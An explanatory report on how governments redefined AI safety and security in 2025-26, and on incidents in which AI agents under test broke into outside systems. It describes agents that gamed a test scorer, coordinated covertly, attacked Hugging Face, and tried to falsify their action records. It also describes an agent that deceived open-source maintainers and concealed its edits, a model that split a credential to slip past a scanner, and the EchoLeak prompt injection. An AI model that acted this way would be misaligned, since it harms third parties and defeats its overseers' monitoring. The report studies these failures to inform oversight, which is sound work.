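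The paper defined AI safety as preventing harm from AI, whether deliberate or accidental. AI security meant protecting AI systems from attackers. The institute's remit covered both.

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced at a security conference in Munich that the UK's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. According to the government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name reflected the institute's focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would study criminal misuse of AI with the Home Office, the interior ministry. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle nevertheless said its work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start.

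Kyle was largely right about misuse, because the government had changed the meaning of "security" more than it had changed the institute's work. Under the 2023 definitions, if a terrorist asked a chatbot how to make a nerve agent, that would be a safety problem, because the AI system would be helping to harm the public. Security would cover someone stealing the chatbot. In 2025 "security" meant national security and crime prevention, so the terrorist's request became a security problem and the institute could keep running the same tests.

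Hogarth's claim is harder to accept, because the original plan had a separate area for harm to society, and the AI Safety Institute had appointed the Oxford neuroscientist Chris Summerfield as a research director to lead that work.

Ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) told the chair of a parliamentary committee that his department was dealing with bias through other programmes. He also warned that risks might come from AI models themselves as well as from people who misused them. Loss of control therefore stayed in the remit of a "security" institute, although it is a safety problem by the test of intent.

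### The American institute becomes a centre

The American institute belonged to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. In 2023 the department asked the institute to help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models, and for identifying AI-generated content. In March 2025 *Wired* reported that NIST had removed "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from the skills it wanted in the institute's outside partners, and had asked those partners to reduce "ideological bias".

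On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the U.S. AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. Yet most of the tasks the statement listed for CAISI concerned national security. The center would concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The statement uses the word "safety" only in the institute's old name.

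| | Britain, from February 2025 | United States, from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Misuse for weapons and cyberattacks; safeguards; loss of control | Voluntary agreements with developers; tests for dangerous capabilities; voluntary standards |
| Added | Fraud and child sexual abuse; joint research with the Home Office | Adversaries' AI systems, including hidden backdoors and foreign influence; opposition to "burdensome" foreign regulation |
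| Dropped or not mentioned | Bias | AI-generated content; loss of control |

Observers disagreed about how much the American institute had changed. Carvao (2025) saw the new name as a turn from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and global competitiveness. MacKenzie, writing for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the same core mission under a new name. Both descriptions fit some of CAISI's duties. It kept the tests, but it also had to represent American interests against foreign regulators, which fits poorly with its duty to report impartially on American products.

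### European duties for the largest models

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models that could cause harm on a very large scale, which it calls "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations poses this risk. Since August 2025, the developers of such models have had to notify the European Commission and ensure the model's "safety and security", in the words of PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025). They must test the model (including with deliberate attacks), reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the computers that hold it from attackers.

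A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how a company can meet these duties. Its longest chapter, "Safety and Security", requires companies that sign it to examine four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks, such as threats to fundamental rights. Meta declined to sign the code, and xAI signed only the "Safety and Security" chapter.

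The code puts safety and security measures under separate commitments, but the company describes both in one framework and one report to the Commission's AI Office. This arrangement resembles Johnson and Kelly's proposal for separate teams that exchange information. The exchange matters because a model's safeguards depend on its developer's control of the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model on other computers and train it to stop refusing harmful requests. The developer cannot repair that copy, monitor its users or switch it off.

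The code also lists insider threats, which include both dishonest employees and a model that copies its own weights out of the company, so a malfunctioning model presents the security team with much the same problem as a disloyal engineer. One suggested precaution is to run models in isolated environments.

### What counts as an incident in California

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The definition covers four kinds of event:

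- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, if it results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines partly by a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

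The developer has 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. It reports both security breaches and malfunctions to the same office, so it can report an incident without first deciding which kind it was.

The injury requirement makes the Californian law narrower than it looks. Suppose an employee sells a model's weights to a foreign buyer and nobody has yet been harmed. Under the European code, the company should report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, within five days. Under the Californian definition, the theft alone doesn't count. Legislators included a security event in the law but applied a safety regulator's test, which is whether someone was injured. The Jeep flaw of 2015 would not have met that test either. The law is stricter about deception by a model, which the developer must report even if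 nobody is hurt.

### The Commission asks for information

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the European duties. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can demand documents, obtain access to models and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Within the month the Commission had sent requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia about their safety and security measures and how they train their models. The requests followed several hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Borak, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, 2026). The Commission did not name the recipients. Its vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, said it had left out some developers because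 it had already been in close contact with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

Agence Europe reported that 40 of the 140 staff at the European Commission's AI Office worked on AI safety before the office's new powers began. The EU's cybersecurity agency also helps the office. The Commission has proposed that the AI Office should oversee AI systems built on general-purpose models, so that developers deal with fewer authorities. Leverett and colleagues had preferred to spread such expertise among each industry's regulators, and an office in Brussels that understands a model well may indeed lack knowledge of the places where it is used, such as hospitals.

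### Harms outside the new remits

Critics of the British change mainly objected that it would push aside harms unrelated to spies or criminals. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported the worries of experts including Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of technology.

The AI Security Institute's later work supports this for bias, but much less for other harms. Its examples of research areas include whether models behave as intended, how AI might influence people's views, and how society can cope as AI spreads. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 included a survey in which about a third of British participants had used AI for emotional support or company. Its researchers also worked on the experiments with debating champions. None of this is security as the term was used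 in 2023, and the original plan had listed both psychological effects and persuasion under harm to society.

Those examples do not include bias or discrimination. In his letter, Kyle mentioned a programme that funds ways to reduce bias, but he did not name anyone who would test new models for bias, as the institute had once intended to do. A model that ranks job applicants unfairly could harm far more people, though each less severely, than one that helps a rare poisoner, so it might deserve as much attention if judged by expected loss.

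Harm to workers is a weaker example of what was lost. The minister's 2023 foreword mentioned changes in the labour market, but none of the four testing areas covered jobs, so the renaming could hardly have removed jobs from the testing.

In the United States, political bias came back into the remit as a concern about a rival state. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. The testers also measured how often the models repeated misleading claims favoured by the Chinese government.

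### Secrecy, expertise and access

CAISI's first year gave little sign that its security mandate would lead to secrecy, as some had feared. But *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, requires several agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order rules out compulsory licensing.

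The following week the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while they put the order into effect. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, according to the Journal's account as relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Leverett and colleagues had warned in 2017 that intelligence agencies might come to override safety policy.

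There are good reasons to keep some results secret, since a detailed account of how a model breaks into power stations could help an attacker. But a score, or a description of how testers arrived at it, usually reveals much less. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes using independent research centres that already hold security clearances as assessors, which would allow criticism without publication.

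The order is also narrow. Its threshold depends on cyber capabilities, so it would apparently not cover a model that was good at designing toxins but poor at hacking.

Supporters of a security mandate expect it to bring expertise, access to unreleased models and a sense of urgency. In *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), Budd, a Republican, accepted much of this but objected to the secrecy. He praised the NSA's "world-class" expertise and wanted it to work with CAISI. He also argued that published results help other researchers, and pointed out that CAISI's public work on DeepSeek had warned American businesses about an insecure product.

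Expertise is the best supported of the three arguments for the new names. The British institute's joint work on jailbreak reports, for example, drew on the National Cyber Security Centre's experience with ordinary software flaws. Access is a weaker argument, because both institutes had it under their old names. The British institute began testing models before release while it was still called the AI Safety Institute, and the American agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic date from the Biden administration.

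In Washington, the urgency mostly benefited other agencies. The order set deadlines of 30 and 60 days, and officials finished the testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). CAISI lost one director within days of his appointment in April and the next after a few months. It then received a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to an Associated Press article published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

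In October, a report cited in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* described a plan to transfer three senior CAISSI officials to the White House because of poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Some people told the Associated Press that being closer to the president might bring the centre more money and influence. Others feared that the White House would soften findings that the industry disliked. Outsiders would have trouble noticing such changes because so few findings are public.

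Some joint work still came out. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed with the centre and tested on about 30 models. The models usually gave an answer even when they recognised that it could be used for harm. But Scale, which published the benchmark, also sells services to AI developers.

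Britain is the best evidence that security work doesn't have to be secret. Its AI Security Institute works with the Ministry of Defence's scientists and the intelligence services' cybersecurity centre, and still publishes its findings, including results that embarrass developers. The institute now belongs to the Cabinet Office, close to the prime minister, much as CAISSI's officials may end up close to the president. The difference between the two countries seems to depend more on who can block a report than on the word "security", though two countries are too few to settle the matter.

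## AI agents whose malfunctions are break-ins, 2025 to 2026

A chatbot that only answers questions usually can't hurt anybody until a person acts on the answer. An *AI agent* pursues a task over many steps and can use tools, accounts or networks, so it can do harm directly. Between 20 and 28 July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) each discovered that agents under test had attacked outsiders without any human telling them to. What the testers regarded as malfunctions were break-ins or attempted fraud to the outsiders.

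### A stranger's email

The more familiar danger is that an outsider exploits someone else's agent. In June 2025 the company Aim Security published details of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers an employee's questions using her emails and documents. An attacker could send her an email containing instructions for Copilot. If she later asked a question and Copilot searched her mailbox for the answer, it could find the instructions, follow them and send confidential material to the attacker, even if she had never opened the email. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it had affected no customers.

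A *prompt injection* is a hostile instruction hidden in material that an AI system reads while doing a task. It exploits the same confusion between instructions and other text as many jailbreaks do. But a jailbreaker attacks a model that she is using herself, whereas the Copilot attack targeted the user. The same email would have been nearly harmless if Copilot had been unable to send anything out.

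EchoLeak is clearly a security flaw, because it let an attacker get confidential data, and it fitted easily into the standard catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The attacker only had to write a message that Copilot would treat as a request. No part of Copilot had broken, and nobody had stolen a password. An agent can also misuse its access without any attacker, because of something it learned in training.

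### From a test at OpenAI to Hugging Face

In early July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in which an agent must break into a practice program through one specified flaw. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. It had also tried to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other. About 95 per cent of the agents later involved in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available.

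Some exercises were impossible because the specified flaw could not do what the exercise required. The test's creators put the share at 30 to 40 per cent. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the exercises, or 22 per cent. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat, and some found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared store of software. OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit group that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, to investigate what followed. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

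The agents reached the internet and found login details left exposed by users of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July, about 700 of them attacked the company. They ran programs in its production systems, downloaded four private collections of source code, and obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data. On the way, they took over a workspace that a customer was renting from the cloud company Modal and used someone's account on another service.

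Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face announced three days later that an autonomous agent had attacked it and that it had told the police, although it did not know whose agent it was. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm because agents were also attacking its own systems. The next day, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and on 21 July OpenAI said publicly that its models were responsible.

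The agents apparently attacked to pass a test. Within hours of setting up their message board, they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any exercise. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected an automated scorer to check how they had obtained it. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how this scorer worked. In the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, they found that 97 gave the scorer as a reason and 89 gave solutions or other agents' records. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions. Either way, the agents could have passed without the attack by submitting the answers they already had, because OpenAI had never switched on the check they were trying to get around.

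Many agents acknowledged in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part because the activity was malicious, and a third vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access because it would manipulate a person. Such objections rarely changed what agents did. Of 533 agents that had been active on the message board for some hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent joined in. A search of roughly 1,300 transcripts found three to six agents that had considered alerting a human, and none that had tried.

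In 2016 Johnson distinguished attackers from natural failures by noting that attackers coordinate, try repeatedly and follow a plan. These agents did all three. They divided the work and appointed coordinators, and some gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn from the result. Designers of redundant systems assume that one malfunction does not make the next more likely. That assumption fails when agents can share a stolen password, even if nobody is attacking on purpose.

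The independent findings warrant some caution. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, could not run the main model themselves, and agreed that OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They say they marked any removal that mattered to their conclusions. They also had far too much text to read themselves, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They caught several of these agents' errors and expect that others remain.

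### The warnings before July

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. In late May one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the internal network. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 4 July the agents' heavy activity crashed the software store, and responders then discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the store, repaired the flaw and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July.

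The responders treated the episode as a compromised server, a security problem with a known remedy. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise that the agents' communication mattered. The agents started again on the new server within about a day. A colleague who studied how models misbehave might have predicted this, since the agents' exercises were still impossible.

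### Three organisations and an open-source project

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, according to a company statement quoted in Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026). Tarre's *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations.

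The models were looking for hidden information in what their instructions described as a simulated network with no internet connection, but a mistake in setting up the test environment, which belonged to Anthropic's partner Irregular, had left it connected. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* explains that the models came across real computers and took them for part of the exercise. The first intrusion happened in April. Two of the three organisations had not noticed, according to the headline of Chan's (2026) *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*.

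One of the models, Mythos 5, nearly recognised the mistake. It was about to publish a software package and reasoned that doing so would be a real attack if its surroundings were real. It then "convinced itself that it was still in a simulation", according to Anthropic, as quoted in a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar.

The British institute, by contrast, had deliberately given its agents internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models on two simulated networks, with the developers' filters against hacking switched off. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one run.

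In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent people files and messages designed to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run harmful programs. A member of the public who was suspicious of one piece of code opened it in an isolated environment. AISI's investigation found no resulting harm, though it said several cases had come close to causing it.

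Ten runs in 122 is about 8 per cent, but this is not an estimate of how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. Customers don't get these models with the filters off, and the institute chose a hard exercise. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left public notes and accounts for others working on the same exercise, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions came from a single agent's long effort.

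### Where the definitions break down

| Case | Who intended harm | What failed | Who was affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, 2025 | An attacker, had one used the flaw | Copilot followed instructions in a stranger's email | No customers, according to Microsoft |
| OpenAI's agents, July 2026 | No human; many agents acknowledged that the attack was outside their task | Isolation, response to warnings, and the models' training | Hugging Face, a Modal customer, a user of another service, and OpenAI |
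| Anthropic's tests, from April 2026 | No human; the models had been told the network was simulated | The test partner's set-up, Anthropic's checks, and Mythos 5's judgement | Three organisations |
| AISI's tests, July 2026 | No human; an agent deceived people to complete its task | Limits on internet access, live monitoring, and the models' behaviour | Open-source maintainers and other users of GitHub, a site for sharing code |

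If safety and security are distinguished by what needs protecting, the attack on Hugging Face was a failure of both. It was a safety failure for OpenAI, because its system harmed the outside world, and a security failure for Hugging Face, because the outside world harmed its system. The accident caused the security breach, whereas when a saboteur loosens a lift's brake, the breach causes the accident. Qi and colleagues argued that security is often a precondition for safety, and this case shows that safety can also be a precondition for security. The attack on OpenAI's own systems is even harder to classify, because the agents were part of the system that needed protecting.

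If intent distinguishes safety problems from security problems, all the 2026 cases seem to be safety problems. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part. His colleague Adrien Carreira told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But this definition was of little use to Hugging Face during the attack, because it had to revoke credentials and shut the intruder out a week before it learned who was responsible. The agent that invented false identities is also hard to classify by intent. It fits Lin, Sun and Shroff's description of an adversary quite well, although they presumably had people in mind.

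The 1992 definitions sort services by whether they can do absolute harm. Nobody was injured, so under these definitions all four cases would probably count as security problems. The models' training, where part of the fault lay, would then fall outside the safety engineer's job.

The law has similar gaps. California's category for loss of control requires a death or an injury, so it would not cover the Hugging Face break-in. Its category for deception excludes tests designed to provoke deception, but ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking. At least 96 of OpenAI's agents tested ways to falsify the record of their actions, apparently to fool the scorer. Lawyers could argue either way on whether this got around the developer's monitoring and whether it materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

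### Negligence or misalignment

Some observers see mainly ordinary carelessness. Congressman Greg Casar complained to Anthropic that the earliest intrusion had gone undetected for about three months and that the company began its review only after OpenAI's disclosure. He saw nothing in the company's response to suggest that its own systems would ever have caught the problem. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quoted Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, as saying that a customer had let anyone on the internet run code in its workspace without logging in. In a separate post, Willison (2026) wrote that the British institute had "accidentally attacked other companies".

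Others think the models' behaviour is the main problem. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, called the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence, stressing that this was her personal view. The developers also came to speak of misalignment. OpenAI described its models' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Anthropic at first blamed a misconfigured test environment, but admitted in a later assessment that its pre-release audits had given no warning of "misalignment of this severity".

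Some people also suspected that the incidents were a stunt to show off powerful products, according to Out-Law, which doesn't name them. Hugging Face's announcement counts against that, at least for OpenAI, because Hugging Face had reported the attack to the police before it knew whose agents were responsible.

What the agents wrote before they acted is the best evidence of whether negligence or misalignment was to blame. If a model mistakes a real company for part of an exercise because its instructions say that everything it can reach is simulated, whoever left the network connected is mainly at fault. Such a mistake explains much of what happened in Anthropic's tests, but less of Mythos 5's decision to publish the package. It does not explain the Hugging Face case, where many agents acknowledged that the target was off limits. AISI's evidence is mixed, and the institute cannot yet say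 when its agents thought their actions were real.

Correcting people's mistakes may reduce this behaviour without stopping it. In some of AISI's runs, faulty instructions made the exercise look impossible by permitted means, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed. AISI had not told them to leave outsiders alone, because it did not think models with safety training needed that instruction. OpenAI found in preliminary experiments that agents were less than a hundredth as likely to attack outside systems when they had the instructions and software that its customers use. This supports the charge of negligence, since the company already had a precaution that worked fairly well. However, if the same reduction applied to 700 agents, about seven would still attack, and one agent that posts a stolen password may be enough to cause harm.

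OpenAI's earlier training runs provide a third kind of evidence. When the company examined them, it found that it had sometimes rewarded the behaviour it later condemned. In one exercise, an agent that had to recreate a hidden program got into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received the reward. During one of the runs that produced the research model, agents probed systems outside their task more and more often. So the tendency did not come from one badly designed test. But a company that rewards cheating by mistake has also been careless, and the model becomes misaligned as a result, so carelessness and misalignment overlap as explanations.

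No one outside OpenAI can yet check the evidence from training. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether the agents would have done something worse, and whether the planned repairs address the cause. The inquiry at OpenAI covered none of these questions, so the only account of the training comes from OpenAI. On the evidence so far, negligence largely explains how the agents could reach outsiders, but not why hundreds of them attacked a company that many had acknowledged was outside their task.

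### What the organisations changed

Ordinary security work caught more of this behaviour than safety testing did. General security monitors flagged it at OpenAI and AISI, and a human reviewer stopped the malicious code in the open-source project. Anthropic's safety audits had missed the problem, and the company found its three cases by reading old transcripts after another company's announcement.

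OpenAI stopped all use of the research model by 25 July. It is restricting its test systems' outside connections and adding separate layers of protection, so that one failure won't let an agent escape. It also expanded a system that scans models' written reasoning for signs of cheating or intrusion and is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes. Staff are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face, but nobody outside the company has confirmed this.

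When it trains models, OpenAI plans to penalise unsafe behaviour more consistently and to set thresholds at which staff must intervene. It is also writing a single procedure for incidents of this kind, because they "do not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories". The procedure will specify which safety and security staff must take part and who can stop a test. In June, OpenAI had left the decision to stop a test to the people on call.

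Anthropic temporarily moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security and set new rules for outside testers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced a detailed analysis of the company's own incidents and the British one. The company later added a test with no permitted solution, to see what a model does when it can't succeed honestly. It is also removing training exercises that reward misconduct, but warns that this gets harder as models become more capable.

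AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access for each test, and it is building monitors that can block an agent's actions as they happen. It is also checking that every exercise has a permitted solution. AISI is studying the incident from both cybersecurity and alignment perspectives, and it intends to have METR review it independently.

Once they knew what had happened, all three organisations disclosed it faster than car makers had disclosed their flaws. Fiat Chrysler took a year and a half to offer owners a repair for the Jeep. Anthropic identified its three cases on 24 July, contacted the affected organisations on 27 July and told the public on 30 July. It took much longer to discover the cases, and the organisation that Claude entered in April could not protect itself in the meantime. Anthropic said it was approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone",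 even though the misconfigured environment was Irregular's. Casar was not satisfied and wrote to the company again.

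## How combined risks are assessed, with worked examples

A company that deploys an AI agent has to judge beforehand what harm the agent might do, whether through a fault, an attack or both. Khlaaf argued in 2023 that AI developers had borrowed methods for this from safety and security engineers without noticing the methods' limits. *We need a new way to measure AI security* (2023) announced that Trail of Bits, the security company that published her paper, was starting a service that combined the two fields' methods. She was writing before agents could pay bills, but most of her criticisms apply to agents as well.

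### Methods that measure something else

Safety engineers use failure rates for hardware that wears out. Khlaaf objects to using them for AI models because a model's failures come from its design and its data, and the design determines only how the model learns, not what it learns. For example, a program that looks for skin cancer may miss tumours on dark skin because its training pictures included too few such tumours. No part has failed, so failure rates for the parts would not reveal the problem.

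Security engineers score software weaknesses by how severe they are and how likely somebody is to exploit them. Some AI researchers proposed paying outsiders to report harmful AI behaviour and ranking the reports with similar scores. Khlaaf replies that the scores are subjective even in computer security, and that they rank individual weaknesses, not harm.

Khlaaf also objects to AI developers using the term "red teaming" for provoking a model into harmful answers and then retraining it, which she would call boundary testing or stress testing. In computer security, a red team stages a realistic attack to find out whether an organisation notices it and responds well. Her objection is a little too strict, since a tester who tries jailbreaks does measure how well a guardrail resists attack. But a developer can collect thousands of provoked answers and still not know whether its staff would recognise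 an intrusion. OpenAI's staff missed several warnings before the attack on Hugging Face.

Khlaaf proposes treating a threat as one kind of hazard. Assessors then start from the harm and consider attacks among its possible causes. This makes it harder to overlook an attack that injures people, or to spend the whole budget on a flaw that couldn't hurt anyone. However, assessors normally rate a hazard's likelihood as well as its severity, and attackers don't act at random.

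### Where a system should work

An *operational design domain* is the set of conditions in which an automated system is designed to work. A self-driving car's domain might be motorways in clear weather. Tests on motorways would then be no evidence that it can handle a city in snow. Khlaaf extends the idea to other AI systems. Her version covers the application, the people involved, the routes by which harm can arise, characteristics such as race and disability, and the assets at stake. Assessors list the hazards of each combination of these elements.

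They then give each hazard a *hazard risk index*, a number for severity followed by a letter for frequency. The numbers run from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor), and the letters from A (frequent) to E (improbable). Khlaaf rates the skin cancer example 2B, meaning critical and probable. The assessors add safeguards, rate the hazard again, and repeat this until no unacceptable risk remains.

One objection is that a general-purpose model has no fixed domain, since people ask the same chatbot about homework, contracts and chest pains. Khlaaf answers that assessors should consider each use separately, much as aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design rather than vehicles in general. That works for a hospital or a bank that uses a model for one job, but it helps the developer less, because customers may find new uses at any time.

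An agent can also leave its domain without anyone's help. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that was told to post its results only on the company's internal Slack. It was working on a public benchmark whose instructions were to post results on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its isolated environment, then posted its results on GitHub. A written description of its domain would not have stopped it, so an agent's domain also needs barriers.

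Khlaaf's paper does not cover how to estimate likelihoods, and she calls failure probabilities for AI systems an open problem. A rating of 2B may therefore look more exact than the evidence behind it. Two calculations show how much an assessor can learn from a likelihood, and when it stops being useful.

### One input in a million

Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one input in a million, and people use it ten million times a day. The expected number of dangerous answers per day is

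$$10{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} = 10$$

If the failures are independent, there will be between 4 and 16 of them on about 96 days in 100. A developer could plan for that, for instance by hiring enough people to deal with complaints.

The accidental failure rate does not limit an attacker who knows which input causes the failure. If the developer reduces that rate a thousandfold, ordinary users will get a dangerous answer about once every 100 days, but an attacker with an input that still works can get one whenever she likes.

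The rate does matter to an attacker who hasn't found the input yet. If she tries inputs at random, she needs a million attempts on average, or about 28 hours at ten attempts per second. If the developer limits each account to 1,000 attempts a day, she would need nearly three years with one account but only a day with a thousand. A clever search would be faster, so these figures are more useful for comparing limits than for predicting how long the model will stay safe.

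### What 3,000 clean tests show

Suppose a developer tests a model on 3,000 inputs and finds no failures. Let *p* be the true failure rate. The chance of 3,000 clean results is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 3,000 times. The highest rate that leaves at least a 5 per cent chance of such a run satisfies

$$(1-p)^{3000} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/3000} \approx 0.001$$

The developer can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 0.1 per cent. At ten million uses a day, that rate would still allow up to 10,000 failures daily. The same tests would have had only a 0.3 per cent chance of finding the fault that affects one input in a million. To rule out a failure rate above one in a million with the same confidence, the developer would need about three million tests without a failure.

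The calculation also assumes that the test inputs are independent and drawn from the same population as those the model will meet in use. If the developer wrote 100 questions and reworded each one 30 times, and all versions of a question always pass or fail together, there are only 100 independent tests, and the limit rises to about 3 per cent. An attacker deliberately violates the second assumption by looking for inputs unlike the ones in the tests. A model may also violate it if it detects that it is being tested and behaves better than usual.

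Agents add the difficulty that a task may have thousands of steps. With a failure rate of 0.1 per cent per step and independent steps, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 steps is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%$$

Steps in a real task depend on each other, and some harm appears only when they are combined. In another of OpenAI's examples, a scanner blocked a model because its program contained a login credential. The model split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the program ran. A monitor that checked steps one at a time could have accepted each one. OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, and it now also monitors whole sequences of actions.

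### The same fault in every copy

All copies of a model have the same learned numbers, so they tend to have the same faults. Suppose 10,000 firms each use a copy, and each firm has a one in 10,000 chance of a serious failure on a given day. If the failures are independent, about one firm has a failure each day. If all copies always fail together, no firm has a failure on 9,999 days out of 10,000, and all 10,000 firms have one on the remaining day.

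Expected loss is the same in both cases, but the worst day is far worse in the second. Real systems fall between the two, because firms give their agents different instructions and a model's answers vary from one run to the next. A firm that sees only its own copy can't tell how closely its failures would match those of other firms. The vendor is better placed to find out, and can also repair or switch off every copy at once.

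Shared faults also weaken the common precaution of using one AI system to check another. If three independent checkers each miss 1 per cent of hostile emails, all three will miss one in a million, but three copies that miss the same emails will together miss one in a hundred. Using a different model as the checker may help, though inputs that fool one model often fool others. A simple program that follows fixed rules has very different weaknesses.

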